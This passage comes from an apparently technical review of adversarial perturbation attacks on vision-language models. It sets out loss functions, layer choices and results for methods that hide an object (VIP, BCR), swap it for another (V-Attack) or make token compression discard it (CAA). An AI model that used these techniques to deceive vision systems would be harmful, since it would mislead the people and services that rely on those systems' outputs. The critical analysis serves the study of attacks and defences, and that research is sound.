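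LLaVA behaves differently when the loss contains only the value term. The attack fails on more than half of the images and leaves the ROI looking blurred. The researchers inspected some of the answers by hand and found that LLaVA had replaced the object with a related one, such as a bird for a hen or a sea anemone for a lionfish.

"Bird" is still correct for a hen, so the model may only have lost detail. Calling the lionfish a "sea anemone" is an error, but it could have come either from the fish's blurred colours and spines or from the association between reefs and sea anemones. Both captions remain close in meaning to the originals, which helps explain why the configuration that hides objects least often on LLaVA has the highest caption similarity in the table, 0.732.

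### How many layers to attack

VIP hides objects from LLaVA surprisingly well, given that its loss covers only the first encoder layer. Later layers can still attend to the dog, and the dog's tokens still reach the language model. Blocked attention in one layer therefore cannot explain a detection rate of 1.7 per cent, so the perturbation must also have changed what the tokens represent. Attention maps from Brachemi Meftah and colleagues show attention moving away from the ROI in the attacked layers. The maps confirm that the optimisation worked as intended, but they don't establish that the shift in attention hid the object.

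For BLIP-2, the researchers varied the number of attacked layers:

| Layers attacked | Detection | Caption similarity (SBERT) | SSIM | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 0.264 | 0.488 | 89 s |
| 2 | 31.9% | 0.389 | 0.517 | 111 s |
| 4 | 33.2% | 0.341 | 0.518 | 127 s |
| 8 | 11.0% | 0.341 | 0.736 | 81 s |
| 16 | 6.5% | 0.308 | 0.851 | 61 s |
| 24 | 6.1% | 0.302 | 0.893 | 67 s |
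| 32 | 65.4% | 0.454 | 0.984 | 38 s |

Attacking more layers makes the perturbation less visible up to 24 layers, but beyond that the attack becomes far less effective at hiding the object. The same happens with InstructBLIP, which detects the hidden object 10.5 per cent of the time when 24 layers are attacked and 79.1 per cent when 32 are. When only one layer is attacked, its detection rate is 6 per cent, but the image is badly degraded, with an SSIM of 0.541.

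The researchers attribute the collapse to the mixing of patches after about the 24th layer. However, the 32-layer loss still includes the first 24 layers, where the attack works. The 32-layer runs were also the shortest and hardly changed the images. If the optimiser had kept working while the model still saw the object, we would expect longer runs and larger changes. Many runs probably ended because the loss had stopped improving. Adding the deeper layers may have stalled the optimisation, whether or not their tokens still correspond to patches. Comparing an attack on layers 1 to 24 that ran for the full 1,500 steps with an attack on layers 25 to 32 alone would help to separate the two explanations.

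### A budget can make the captions worse

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested two perturbation budgets on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. At a budget of 20/255, the changes were hard to see (SSIM of about 0.94 on both models), but detection rose to 30.8 per cent for BLIP-2 and 39.6 per cent for InstructBLIP.

At $\epsilon = 0.2$, detection was 12.2 and 7.9 per cent, and SBERT similarity fell to about 0.18 on both models, compared with 0.302 without a budget. The images also looked worse, with SSIM falling from 0.893 to 0.804 for BLIP-2 and from 0.864 to 0.638 for InstructBLIP.

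Oddly, limiting the changes produced larger visible changes. The researchers point out that the right budget depends on an image's texture, so a single limit can be too generous for flat areas. But the limit alone can't have caused the worse result, because any perturbation it allows is also available without it. The two searches must have taken different paths or stopped at different times. Guesmi and Shafique later used the same budget of 0.2 to compare VIP with their own attack, so they tested VIP at the setting where its captions are least similar to the originals.

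### How much a "no" proves

The detection figures probably overstate how reliably VIP hides an object, because each run stops when the model fails to detect the object, and the researchers then measure detection. The model is tested every 100 steps, so a 1,500-step run has up to 15 chances to end on a "no".

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the damage to the picture made the model's answer erratic, with a 20 per cent chance of "no" at each test. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "no" would be

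$$1 - 0.8^{15} \approx 0.96$$

In practice, answers at successive tests are not independent, since the image changes gradually. But a run that stops at the first "no" may also leave the image only just past the point where the answer changes, so a differently worded question, such as "What animal is on the rug?", might still lead the model to identify the dog. Asking several new questions after the run would have tested this.

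A model can also answer "no" because the perturbation has damaged the image as a whole. The researchers scored only questions about the hidden object, where the right answer was always "yes", so they can't rule out a general bias towards "no". Asking about real objects outside the ROI would have tested for this bias, though ImageNet photographs offer few such objects when the main object fills most of the frame.

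Brachemi Meftah and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the model still detects the object, if SSIM falls below 0.7 or if the caption no longer resembles the original. They show examples of failures but do not report how many images pass all three tests, and they set no threshold for caption similarity. Their main result, a 98 per cent reduction in detection, covers only the first test. LLaVA's average SSIM of 0.769 is not far above the cut-off, so some of its images probably fail on quality even though the object is hidden.

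### Pushing tokens away from their original meaning

The baseline for VIP was PRM (Patch Representation Misalignment), which Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, designed to disrupt whole images. PRM minimises the cosine similarity between each token's clean vector $f_l^p$ and its attacked vector $f_l'^p$, over all layers $l$ and tokens $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = \sum_{l} \sum_{p} \frac{f_l^p \cdot f_l'^p}{\|f_l^p\|\,\|f_l'^p\|}$$

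This loss depends only on a vector's direction. Shrinking a vector from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2) leaves its cosine similarity to the original at 1, while turning it to (4, −3) lowers the similarity to 0 without changing its length. PRM therefore leaves normal-sized vectors with the wrong content, and other tokens can still attend to them. Unlike a re-encoding attack, PRM doesn't specify what the new content should be.

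Hu and colleagues chose cosine similarity because CLIP is trained to compare images with captions using the same measure, which suggests that a feature vector's direction carries most of its meaning. Attacking each patch separately worked better than treating all of an image's features as one long vector. *VEAttack* (2025), a later whole-image attack, also targets patch tokens. VLMs typically rely on patch tokens rather than the CLS token, so a perturbation aimed at CLS affects them only indirectly.

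To compare PRM with VIP, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues restricted it to the patches in the ROI and gave it the same maximum number of steps and the same stopping rule. They kept Hu and colleagues' other settings, which include a budget of 8/255. VIP's main results had no budget, so its results at 20/255 are a fairer comparison:

| Model | Attack | Budget | Detection | SSIM | Caption similarity (SBERT) |
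|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | PRM | 8/255 | 19.6% | 0.987 | 0.114 |
| BLIP-2 | VIP | 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.274 |
| BLIP-2 | VIP | None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.302 |
| InstructBLIP | PRM | 8/255 | 34.1% | 0.987 | 0.147 |
| InstructBLIP | VIP | 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.293 |
| InstructBLIP | VIP | None | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.302 |

Under a budget, PRM hides the object more often than VIP, even though VIP is allowed to change pixels two and a half times as much. Without a budget, VIP hides the object more often on all three models, although PRM's detection rates fall to between 13 and 18 per cent. PRM's captions also drift further from the originals without a budget. VIP preserves captions better in every comparison.

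The gap explanation has to account for PRM, which leaves active tokens at every position and still changes the captions more than VIP does. An attack evidently doesn't need to suppress a region to damage a caption. Tokens with the wrong content may do more harm than suppressed ones, since attention spreads that content to the rest of the image.

The perturbation can also introduce an object. In one example from Hu and colleagues, most of the attacked models reported a person who wasn't in the picture, although the models had different designs and tasks. LLaVA's captions for the clean image, the attacked image and the perturbation alone suggested that the perturbation had its own meaning, which combined with the photograph's. One example isn't enough to tell how common this is. But if it happens with VIP, an invented object could come from the perturbation alone, without the model filling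 a gap with what it expects from the context.

The value vectors that VIP shrinks can carry content chosen by an attacker. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) steers the encoder's value vectors towards a target so that one image produces the attacker's chosen output across many prompts. VIP's loss penalises only the length of the value vectors, so it does not control their direction.

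### Disturbing attention without choosing an object

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, also attack an encoder's attention, but across the whole image. For $n$ patch tokens, their attention loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{h} \sum_{i,j} A^{\text{clean}}_{h,ij}\, A^{\text{adv}}_{h,ij}$$

The loss falls when patches stop attending to whatever they attended to in the clean image. In the earlier example, a rug patch gave weights of 0.67 to itself, 0.24 to a dog patch and 0.09 to a sofa patch. Its contribution to the sum is 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09² = 0.51 if nothing changes, and 0.09 if all its attention moves to the sofa. VIP would remove only the rug patch's attention to the dog.

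Silva and colleagues used CLIP to make perturbations within 8/255 for 1,000 COCO photographs, then had a version of BLIP-2 caption the perturbed images. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human ones. The attention loss alone lowered the score from 129 to 8, while a loss that disrupts the encoder's final embeddings lowered it to 19. After the attack, the captions for photographs of a skier, two girls with doughnuts and several dishes of food included descriptions of grapes in a glass of water and a painting of a woman.

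These pictures had no suppressed object, and the captions did not fit the remaining context. General damage to attention is enough to make a VLM invent objects. The effect may be smaller with VIP, which targets one region, but VIP also redirects the attention of every background token and has no term to limit the effects of doing so. Silva and colleagues found that attacking the last layer was slightly more effective than attacking earlier ones. For an attack on the whole image, it doesn't matter whether each token still corresponds to its patch.

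*Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tries to increase attention in the language model. VLM captions often contain their own attention sinks, such as a full stop or an article, and the researchers observed that descriptions tend to become less accurate after one. At each step, the attack finds the generated token whose internal vector is most similar to the average input vector, then adjusts the image's pixels so that later tokens attend more to that token.

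GPT-4 judged the resulting captions sentence by sentence. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 59.6 per cent of sentences for clean images and 65.1 per cent for images attacked at a budget of 8/255. Random noise of the same size slightly lowered the rate, to 57.4 per cent. The attack's advantage over noise is less convincing on MiniGPT-4, another open VLM. The attack raised that model's rate from 58.1 to 64.6 per cent, but random noise at 2/255 raised it to 63.4 per cent.

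In one example, a man sits at a breakfast table with a bowl of cereal. As the attack progressed, LLaVA added a cup to its description and later called the man a woman. The cup fits the scene, as it would if the model were guessing from context, but the attack had not hidden anything. If more than half of the sentences in a detailed caption of an unattacked image already contain an error, many of the false objects in a caption after VIP may also have nothing to do with the attack.

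### Other models

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested each perturbation only on the model they made it for. This is a serious omission for privacy, because someone who posts a photograph doesn't know which VLM will process it.

Attacks probably transfer to some extent between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which use the same type of encoder. If the encoder weights are identical, VIP has the same loss and gradients on both models for a given photograph, and the two runs differ only in when they stop. This may explain why both models have an average SBERT similarity of 0.302. Transfer between these two models would not show whether attacks also transfer to LLaVA, which has a different encoder and a larger input size.

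Hu and colleagues made PRM perturbations using a smaller CLIP encoder than LLaVA's, and LLaVA's CIDEr captioning score still fell from 106.9 to 57.0. Its accuracy on a visual question-answering test fell less sharply, from 54.1 to 37.6 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to shortcuts that models learn from language, which let them guess some answers without relying on the image.

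Silva and colleagues found that their attack transferred poorly between models in image and text retrieval. Images perturbed to fool one CLIP encoder made a second, convolutional CLIP encoder rank a wrong caption first only about 6 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues found that images perturbed using LLaVA raised the hallucination rate of Shikra, another VLM, by 10.9 percentage points, but images perturbed using InstructBLIP barely changed LLaVA's rate.

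These attacks only need to make the second model's output worse. But VIP would have to hide the same object and leave the same background intact, even though the second model's encoder divides the image into different patches and has learned different attention patterns.

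## Re-encoding the object as background, and the direct comparison with suppression

In March 2026, Guesmi and Shafique published Background-Consistent Re-encoding (BCR), an attack that hides an object without weakening its tokens. It changes a photograph's pixels until the encoder represents a dog's patches, for example, much as it represents the rug around them. In their tests on ImageNet, BCR hid objects about as often as VIP, and the captions described more of the scene. InstructBLIP's hallucination rate was 0.43 after VIP and 0.19 after BCR. Guesmi and Shafique conclude that models invent objects because suppression leaves a discontinuity in the image's representation, not because the object is missing. Their results suggest that BCR damages captions less than VIP does, but the comparison can't establish what causes the hallucinations, and several of the published figures are hard to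 reconcile with one another.

### How BCR changes the tokens

BCR minimises a sum of four losses, shown here with the weights from the main experiments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCR}} = \sum_{l}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{stat}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dict}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}\right) + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}}$$

The first three depend on the token vectors at a few chosen encoder layers $l$, and the last depends on the pixels. As with VIP, the attacker lowers the loss by adjusting the pixels step by step.

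The statistical loss compares the ROI tokens ($r$) with the background tokens ($b$):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stat}} = \|\mu_r - \mu_b\|_2^2 + \|\sigma_r - \sigma_b\|_2^2$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry of the vectors. In the earlier one-number example, the object tokens were 10 and 10 and the background tokens were 2 and 4. The means are 10 and 3 and the standard deviations are 0 and 1, so the loss is 49 + 1 = 50. Changing both object tokens to 3 would still leave a loss of 1, because their standard deviation would be 0 and the background's is 1. Changing them to 2 and 4 brings the loss to zero. The standard deviation term therefore discourages the block of identical tokens that mean replacement creates.

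Matching each entry separately isn't enough. Suppose the background tokens are (0, 0) and (6, 6). Object tokens of (0, 6) and (6, 0) have the same mean and standard deviation in each entry, but no background token combines the entries in that way. The dictionary loss penalises such combinations. It compares each object token $z_{r,i}$ with a weighted average of the background tokens:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{r,i}\cdot z_{b,j}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_{r,i}\cdot z_{b,k}/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dict}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_r|}\sum_{i}\Big\|z_{r,i} - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}z_{b,j}\Big\|_2^2$$

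For the object token (0, 6), the dot products with the two background tokens are 0 and 36, so nearly all the weight goes to (6, 6), at a squared distance of 36. Guesmi and Shafique set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.07, which multiplies every difference between scores by about 14, so a single background token will often dominate the average. That token may not be the most similar one, since dot products also grow with vector length.

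The preservation loss penalises any change to the background tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_b|}\sum_{j}\left\|z_{b,j}(x^{\text{adv}}) - z_{b,j}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

VIP has no equivalent. The last term, total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. Its stated purpose is to smooth the perturbation, but the formula uses the attacked image itself, so it also rewards smoothing away the dog's fur.

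All three token losses apply to the whole token vector, including the part carried by the residual path. BCR is therefore meant to change the dog's tokens themselves, whereas VIP leaves them in place and reduces how much information other tokens take from them.

### Why BCR targets late layers

BCR applies its losses to layers 21 to 24 of LLaVA's encoder and to layers 22 to 25 for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Guesmi and Shafique reason that early layers represent edges and textures, while deeper ones represent the meanings that the language model uses. They compared three depths on InstructBLIP:

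| Layers with BCR losses | Concealment success | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Late | 0.91 | 0.18 |

The concealment scores support the BCR paper's choice of layers. The paper describes its late setting, layers 22 to 25, as the final four blocks, but Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attacked the same type of encoder up to layer 32, so these can't be the last four. They are around the depth where attention in BLIP-2's encoder stops being mostly local. BCR's success there suggests that an attack can still control what the model reports about a region when the region's tokens contain information from many patches.

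The hallucination rate rises from 0.07 to 0.18 with later layers, although the table's caption describes it as falling. The ratio of hallucination to concealment success does fall, from 0.32 to 0.20. Even so, InstructBLIP invented more objects as BCR became better at hiding the target, although all three versions used the same continuity losses. We would expect this if the missing object itself leads the model to fill in something else. Changes to the late layers may also simply alter the generated caption more.

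### Turning the object into something else

Re-encoding can also give the object a different identity. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a model report a chosen replacement, such as a cat where the photograph shows a dog. The attacker supplies only the words "dog" and "cat", with no bounding box. The attack doesn't need the target model's weights because it uses several public CLIP models as stand-ins.

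For each CLIP model, the attack takes the value vectors of all patches in the last layer and passes them through an extra self-attention step. It then measures the cosine similarity $s_i$ between each resulting vector and the word "dog", and selects the patches above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarity. If the similarities ran from 0.04 to 0.28, for example, the threshold would be 0.16. The attack changes the pixels to maximise

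$$\sum_{i \in \text{selected}} \left[s_i(\text{cat}) - s_i(\text{dog})\right]$$

over all the stand-in models, within a budget of 16/255. Without the selection step, the score on questions to DeepSeek-VL, an open VLM, fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

Nie and colleagues target value vectors because they found that late patch vectors contain a lot of information about the whole image. In the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses, a few entries dominate the patch vectors, and the same entries are prominent in the CLS token, while the value vectors are more even. In one photograph, the highest similarity to the word "dog" was 0.28 among the value vectors and 0.22 among the patch vectors. When Nie and colleagues ran an otherwise identical attack on patch vectors, it was less successful on every model they tested.

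This could be a problem for BCR, which uses patch vectors from a similar depth. If those vectors mix information from across the image, the rug's tokens in the clean photograph already contain some information about the dog. The preservation loss then protects that information, and the dictionary loss may pull the dog's tokens towards it. BCR still hides most objects, but with a budget more than three times as large.

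Nie and colleagues tested 300 COCO photographs and had GPT-4o score the answers. An answer scored 1 if it named only the replacement, 0 if it named only the original object, and 0.5 in all other cases, which the supplement to *V-Attack* says include ambiguous and unrelated answers. On average over four VLMs, captions scored 0.567 and answers to questions 0.560, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for M-Attack, the strongest earlier method. They call these averages success rates, but because of the half points, an average of 0.567 could mean that anywhere from 13 to 57 per cent of captions named only the replacement.

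The attack also transferred to commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. Captions scored 0.668 on GPT-4o, 0.534 on GPT-5 and 0.263 on Claude 4. Guesmi and Shafique say BCR also applies to black-box models, but in their experiments they assume the attacker has full access to the weights.

When V-Attack succeeds, a model names a cat that isn't there, even though the attack masks no region and blocks no attention. So a model can report a false object without any gap in the representation. This doesn't refute the claim that suppression causes errors by leaving a gap, because V-Attack plants the false evidence deliberately. But it does suggest that continuity alone doesn't prevent a model from reporting false objects, and that BCR depends on making the region resemble something harmless, in this case the background.

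### How the comparison scores a caption

Guesmi and Shafique use a parser to extract the set of objects $O(c)$ from the caption of the clean image and $O(c')$ from the caption of the attacked one. Concealment success is 1 if the target is in $O(c)$ but not in $O(c')$, and 0 otherwise. The other two main scores are

$$\text{Preservation} = \frac{|O(c) \cap O(c')|}{|O(c)|}, \qquad \text{Hallucination} = \frac{|U|}{|O(c')|}$$

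where $U$ is the set of new objects that a detector called GLIP can't find in the attacked image. GLIP searches an image for whatever a text query names, and it counts an object as present if its confidence is above 0.3. A fourth score, semantic drift, is one minus the cosine similarity between the two captions' vectors.

These rules can misjudge a caption. The parser extracts noun phrases, so it may treat "painting" or "scene" as an object. If "sofa" changes to "couch" in a caption, the sofa counts as lost, although GLIP should find the couch and not count it as invented. GLIP receives only the main noun of a longer phrase, so "teddy bear" becomes "bear", which GLIP could confirm in a photograph of a real bear.

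Short captions can also get good hallucination scores, as they do on CHAIR. The preservation score partly corrects for this, because a caption that leaves out the sofa and the lamp loses points.

### BCR against masking, PRM and VIP

The tests used 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and a set of more crowded COCO scenes. Annotated bounding boxes marked the objects to hide. Each cell below gives concealment success, preservation and hallucination, in that order:

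| Images | Attack | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Masking | 1.00 / 0.41 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.52 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.55 / 0.45 |
| ImageNet | PRM | 0.66 / 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.34 / 0.66 |
| ImageNet | VIP | 0.93 / 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.96 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.48 |
| ImageNet | BCR | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 0.83 / 0.17 | 0.98 / 0.86 / 0.14 |
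| COCO | Masking | 1.00 / 0.37 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.39 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.41 / 0.59 |
| COCO | PRM | 0.63 / 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.60 / 0.40 |
| COCO | VIP | 0.80 / 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.88 / 0.48 / 0.52 |
| COCO | BCR | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.23 | 0.92 / 0.79 / 0.21 | 0.95 / 0.82 / 0.18 |

BCR has the best preservation and hallucination scores for every model on both sets of images. Its captions also drift less, with semantic drift on ImageNet of 0.08 to 0.13, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for VIP. The perturbation is less visible, with an SSIM of 0.94 to 0.96 for BCR and 0.65 to 0.80 for VIP.

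The results for the other attacks are less consistent with the idea of a gap. On ImageNet, PRM has a higher hallucination rate than masking on all three models, although PRM leaves active tokens at every position. On COCO, PRM has a lower rate than both masking and VIP. The claim can still apply to PRM if "discontinuity" includes any unusual token, but it is then hard to predict which attack should cause the most errors.

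VIP's hallucination rate is also higher on COCO than on ImageNet. Objects in COCO scenes generally take up less of the picture, so suppressing a larger region doesn't seem to lead to more invented objects. Crowded scenes do give the model more context to guess from, and more background for an attack to damage.

### Three explanations for the invented objects

The argument for an abnormal gap is that the language model is trained on visual tokens from intact photographs, where even a bare wall or an empty rug produces ordinary tokens, while suppression produces tokens unlike any of these. The language model must still choose the next word, so when the signal from one region is unreliable, it relies on what usually appears in such scenes. Guesmi and Shafique can point out that their comparison keeps concealment almost constant. On ImageNet, InstructBLIP's captions omit the target in 93 per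 cent of cases after VIP and 92 per cent after BCR. If the object's absence alone caused the hallucinations, their rates should be similar, yet one is more than twice the other. Jain and colleagues found that retraining image classifiers on masked photographs removed much of the damage that black squares caused, which gives this account some independent support.

The rival explanation is that the model fills in from expectation whenever it lacks evidence, whether or not the tokens look abnormal. This also predicts BCR's advantage. Both attacks remove the dog from the caption, but after VIP the model has little evidence about what is in the dog's place, whereas after BCR it has evidence of more rug. Guesmi and Shafique accept that the model fills in from expectation, so the disagreement is about whether an abnormal representation has to trigger it.

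Several studies show that context affects models' answers even without an adversarial attack. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes a test in which a silhouette covered the object. Models recognised the object better when the background was visible, which suggests that they used clues from the scene. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that deliberately designed contexts can induce hallucinations. In *Who Brings the Frisbee* (2024), removing objects, pasting objects in and changing the prompt all affected how much InstructBLIP and another VLM hallucinated, and the effect varied by object.

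Some methods for reducing hallucination depend on the same tendency. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) removes the most salient visual evidence from a second view of the image and contrasts the model's predictions for the two views. This helps only if the predictions without the evidence favour the model's mistakes. It doesn't show whether those mistakes come from expectation or from an abnormal gap, because removing the evidence may create one.

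The third explanation is that VIP damages the rest of the image, which its loss does nothing to prevent. BCR has the preservation loss, and Guesmi and Shafique say its pixel changes lie within the ROI. If VIP alters the tokens for the sofa and the lamp, the caption may misidentify them, even if the tokens at the dog's position have no effect.

Some evidence suggests that an object's surroundings affect how well a model recognises it. In *The Role of Background Information in Reducing Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Tomita, Hayashi and Kaneko (2025) covered everything except the object in question and asked LLaVA-1.5 whether it was there. The model recognised 71.78 per cent of the objects that were present, down from 89.19 per cent with the full photograph. Making the cover slightly transparent raised the figure to 86.72 per cent. Recognition fell most for small objects. A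 lamp might therefore become harder to recognise after an attack changes the dog beside it. But Tomita and colleagues measured missed objects, so their result can't show whether background damage makes a model invent new ones.

In BCR's ablation, removing the preservation loss lowered the preservation score, so at least part of BCR's advantage over VIP probably comes from protecting the background. Adding the same loss to VIP would help test this. If VIP's hallucination rate fell to BCR's level, background damage would be the likely cause of the difference. If it stayed near 0.43, the gap explanation would be much stronger.

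The example captions from InstructBLIP only partly look like guesses from context. Under VIP, one caption added a fire hydrant to a scene with a park bench and pigeons, which a model might well guess from context, but it also described the scene as an abstract painting. Another caption described an underwater photograph as fireworks. The painting and the fireworks are implausible guesses at what is missing, and look more like descriptions of a badly damaged image or of the perturbation itself. When Guesmi and Shafique masked or blurred chickens near a fence, the model reported dogs or cows. Those animals suit the setting, although the outline of the covered area could also have suggested an animal.

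### Checking the published figures

The calculations below don't appear in Guesmi and Shafique's paper, but they use only its definitions and published results, plus some of VIP's figures.

The hallucination and preservation scores add up to exactly 1 in 23 of the 24 combinations of attack, model and image set. With InstructBLIP on ImageNet, for example, VIP scores 0.57 and 0.43, and BCR scores 0.81 and 0.19. The exception is VIP with LLaVA on ImageNet, where the two scores add up to 1.10.

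The definitions don't require the two scores to add up to 1. Preservation divides by the number of objects in the clean caption, and hallucination divides by the number in the attacked caption. In the earlier example, where a cat replaced the dog and the lamp disappeared from the caption, the scores were 0.50 and 0.33, for a total of 0.83. For a single image, the total is 1 if both captions contain the same number of objects and GLIP rejects every new one. It seems unlikely that the averages would add up to 1 to two decimal places in almost every test.

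The hallucination figures may have been calculated as one minus preservation. If so, the table has no separate measurement of invented objects and shows only that BCR's captions keep more of the original ones. If the figures were measured separately, captions gained about one unsupported object for every object they lost, including the target. BCR would then often be replacing the hidden object with an invented one, despite the claim of "hallucination-free" in the paper's title.

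The preservation scores are also surprisingly high, given that hiding the target lowers them. If the clean caption names $n$ objects, a successful attack can score at most $1 - 1/n$. LLaVA has a concealment rate of 0.98 and a preservation score of 0.86 on ImageNet, so even if the attack never removed anything else,

$$0.86 \le 1 - 0.98 \times \text{average}(1/n)$$

The average of $1/n$ can then be at most 0.143, which requires at least about seven objects per caption. LLaVA can produce captions that long. The same calculation gives at least 5.6 objects for BLIP-2 and 4.8 for InstructBLIP, which is harder to believe. InstructBLIP's captions averaged fewer than nine words in Li and colleagues' tests, though with different prompts. The parser may have counted words such as "background" as objects, or the calculation may have left out the target.

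Masking scores 1.00 for concealment on every model. By definition, an attack can succeed only if the clean caption names the target, so all three models must have named it in practically every photograph. But ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and captions often just say "a dog". The experiment must therefore have matched names loosely, selected suitable photographs or used a different test from the one in the definition.

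In the ablation, BCR with all its losses has a hallucination rate of 0.08 on InstructBLIP, compared with 0.18 in the test of late layers and 0.19 in the main ImageNet results. Concealment is almost the same in all three, at 0.91 or 0.92. Preservation in the ablation is 0.83, so hallucination and preservation add up to 0.91 and don't follow the pattern in the main table. A different sample of images could explain some of the discrepancy, but the hallucination rate more than doubles between the ablation and the other results while preservation hardly changes, which suggests that the rate was calculated differently.

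The results for VIP also depend on the budget of 0.2, at which its captions are least faithful. For BLIP-2, Guesmi and Shafique report the same SSIM (0.804) and LPIPS (0.175) for VIP as the earlier study did at this budget. But Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found a caption similarity of 0.178 at that setting, while the newer study's semantic drift of 0.32 corresponds to a similarity of 0.68. PRM's captions also look much closer to the originals in the newer study. The two groups may have used different sentence encoders or scored different sets of images, so the earlier figures can't show how much the budget raised VIP's hallucination rate. Running VIP without a budget, as in its main experiments, would measure that effect.

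### The missing control and BCR's limits

Showing that an object's absence doesn't cause hallucination requires photographs in which the object really is absent. If InstructBLIP invented just as many objects when describing the same room without the dog as it did after VIP, an abnormal gap wouldn't be needed to explain the hallucinations. Guesmi and Shafique don't report this measurement, and their "no attack" condition can't replace it, because the object is still in the image and the hallucination rate is zero by definition. Photographs without the object can be made, as in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, where He, Sun and colleagues ask models about objects removed from the picture.

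One of BCR's own examples does not fit the claim well. In the underwater photograph where VIP led the model to report fireworks, BCR led InstructBLIP to report a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. Guesmi and Shafique call this "a semantic substitution rather than a strict omission" and consider it better than an unrelated object, since sea urchins belong on a coral reef. But the caption still names something that isn't there. GLIP might detect the real object as a sea urchin if the two look alike, in which case the hallucination score would not count the error. The substitution also happened under an attack designed to avoid leaving a gap, so either the context or some remaining visual trace of the object was enough to cause it.

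Guesmi and Shafique acknowledge that small or ambiguous objects are prone to such substitutions. A tie may become part of the clothing, and a utensil may become tableware. This can weaken privacy because the replacement hints at the hidden object's category. They also warn that repeated yes/no questions about the region may still extract information. That would make sense if the protected background tokens already contain traces of the object, as Nie and colleagues' analysis suggests.

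The attack may need changes to work on models that crop images or use irregular patch layouts. All three tested models use a regular grid, and there is no evidence yet that a perturbation made for one works on another. Guesmi and Shafique's project page lists the study as a preprint, with no conference or journal, and no one seems to have replicated it independently.

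## Perturbations that make token compression discard the evidence

Some VLMs discard most of their visual tokens to save computation, which gives an attacker another way to hide evidence. An attack on token compression can make the software rank an object's tokens too low to keep, instead of altering the tokens themselves. The model then answers a question about the altered photograph wrongly with compression on, but correctly with compression off.

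### How compression ranks tokens

Self-attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. Visual tokens often make up around 80 per cent of the sequence, according to Zhang and colleagues. Visual token compression scores each visual token by importance and keeps the $K$ highest-scoring ones, usually without retraining the model.

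Most methods take the score from attention weights. If $R$ is a set of reference tokens in the prompt, the score of visual token $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} A_{ij}$$

FastV, a widely used method, runs all the tokens through two layers of the language model, scores each visual token by the attention it gets from the last token of the prompt, and drops those with low scores. The tokens it keeps therefore depend on the question. VisionZip uses attention from the CLS token inside the vision encoder, so it keeps the same tokens for an image whatever the question. When it keeps 64 tokens, 54 are the highest-ranked patches and the other ten are made by merging the rest.

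Suppose the software keeps the 64 highest-ranked of LLaVA's 576 tokens, and one of the dog's tokens ranks 60th. If a perturbation moves five rug tokens from just below the dog token to just above it, the dog token falls to 65th and the software discards it. Without compression, the same change would hardly matter, because the dog token would lose only a small share of attention.

Zhang and colleagues showed how fragile the ranking is by adding random noise to images from POPE and running FastV with LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, another open VLM. The noise reduced accuracy more when FastV dropped more tokens. When the researchers made FastV keep the tokens it would have chosen for the clean image, accuracy on the noisy images returned almost to its clean level. The noisy tokens evidently still held enough information to answer the questions, and most of the damage came from keeping the wrong ones.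 An optimised perturbation could also damage the tokens themselves, which this test with random noise does not address.

### Raising the background above the evidence

Zhang and colleagues' Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) changes only the least important patches. To make a model lose the dog, it would alter parts of the wall and rug and leave the dog's own pixels alone. The main part of its loss compares each unimportant token $\ell$ with each important token $m$:

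$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{\ell,\,m} \log \sigma(\hat{s}_\ell - \hat{s}_m)$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is a token's score in the attacked image and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as unimportant tokens come to score higher than important ones. A similar term reverses the order among the unimportant tokens, so that the least informative ones rank highest. Another term moves the keys of these tokens towards the queries of the prompt, which raises their attention scores.

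CAA also changes the content of the tokens it promotes so that they hold as little useful information as possible, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic erasure. Leaving this step out lowered their main score from 0.58 to 0.49 on average for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, which suggests that most of the attack's effect comes from the reordering.

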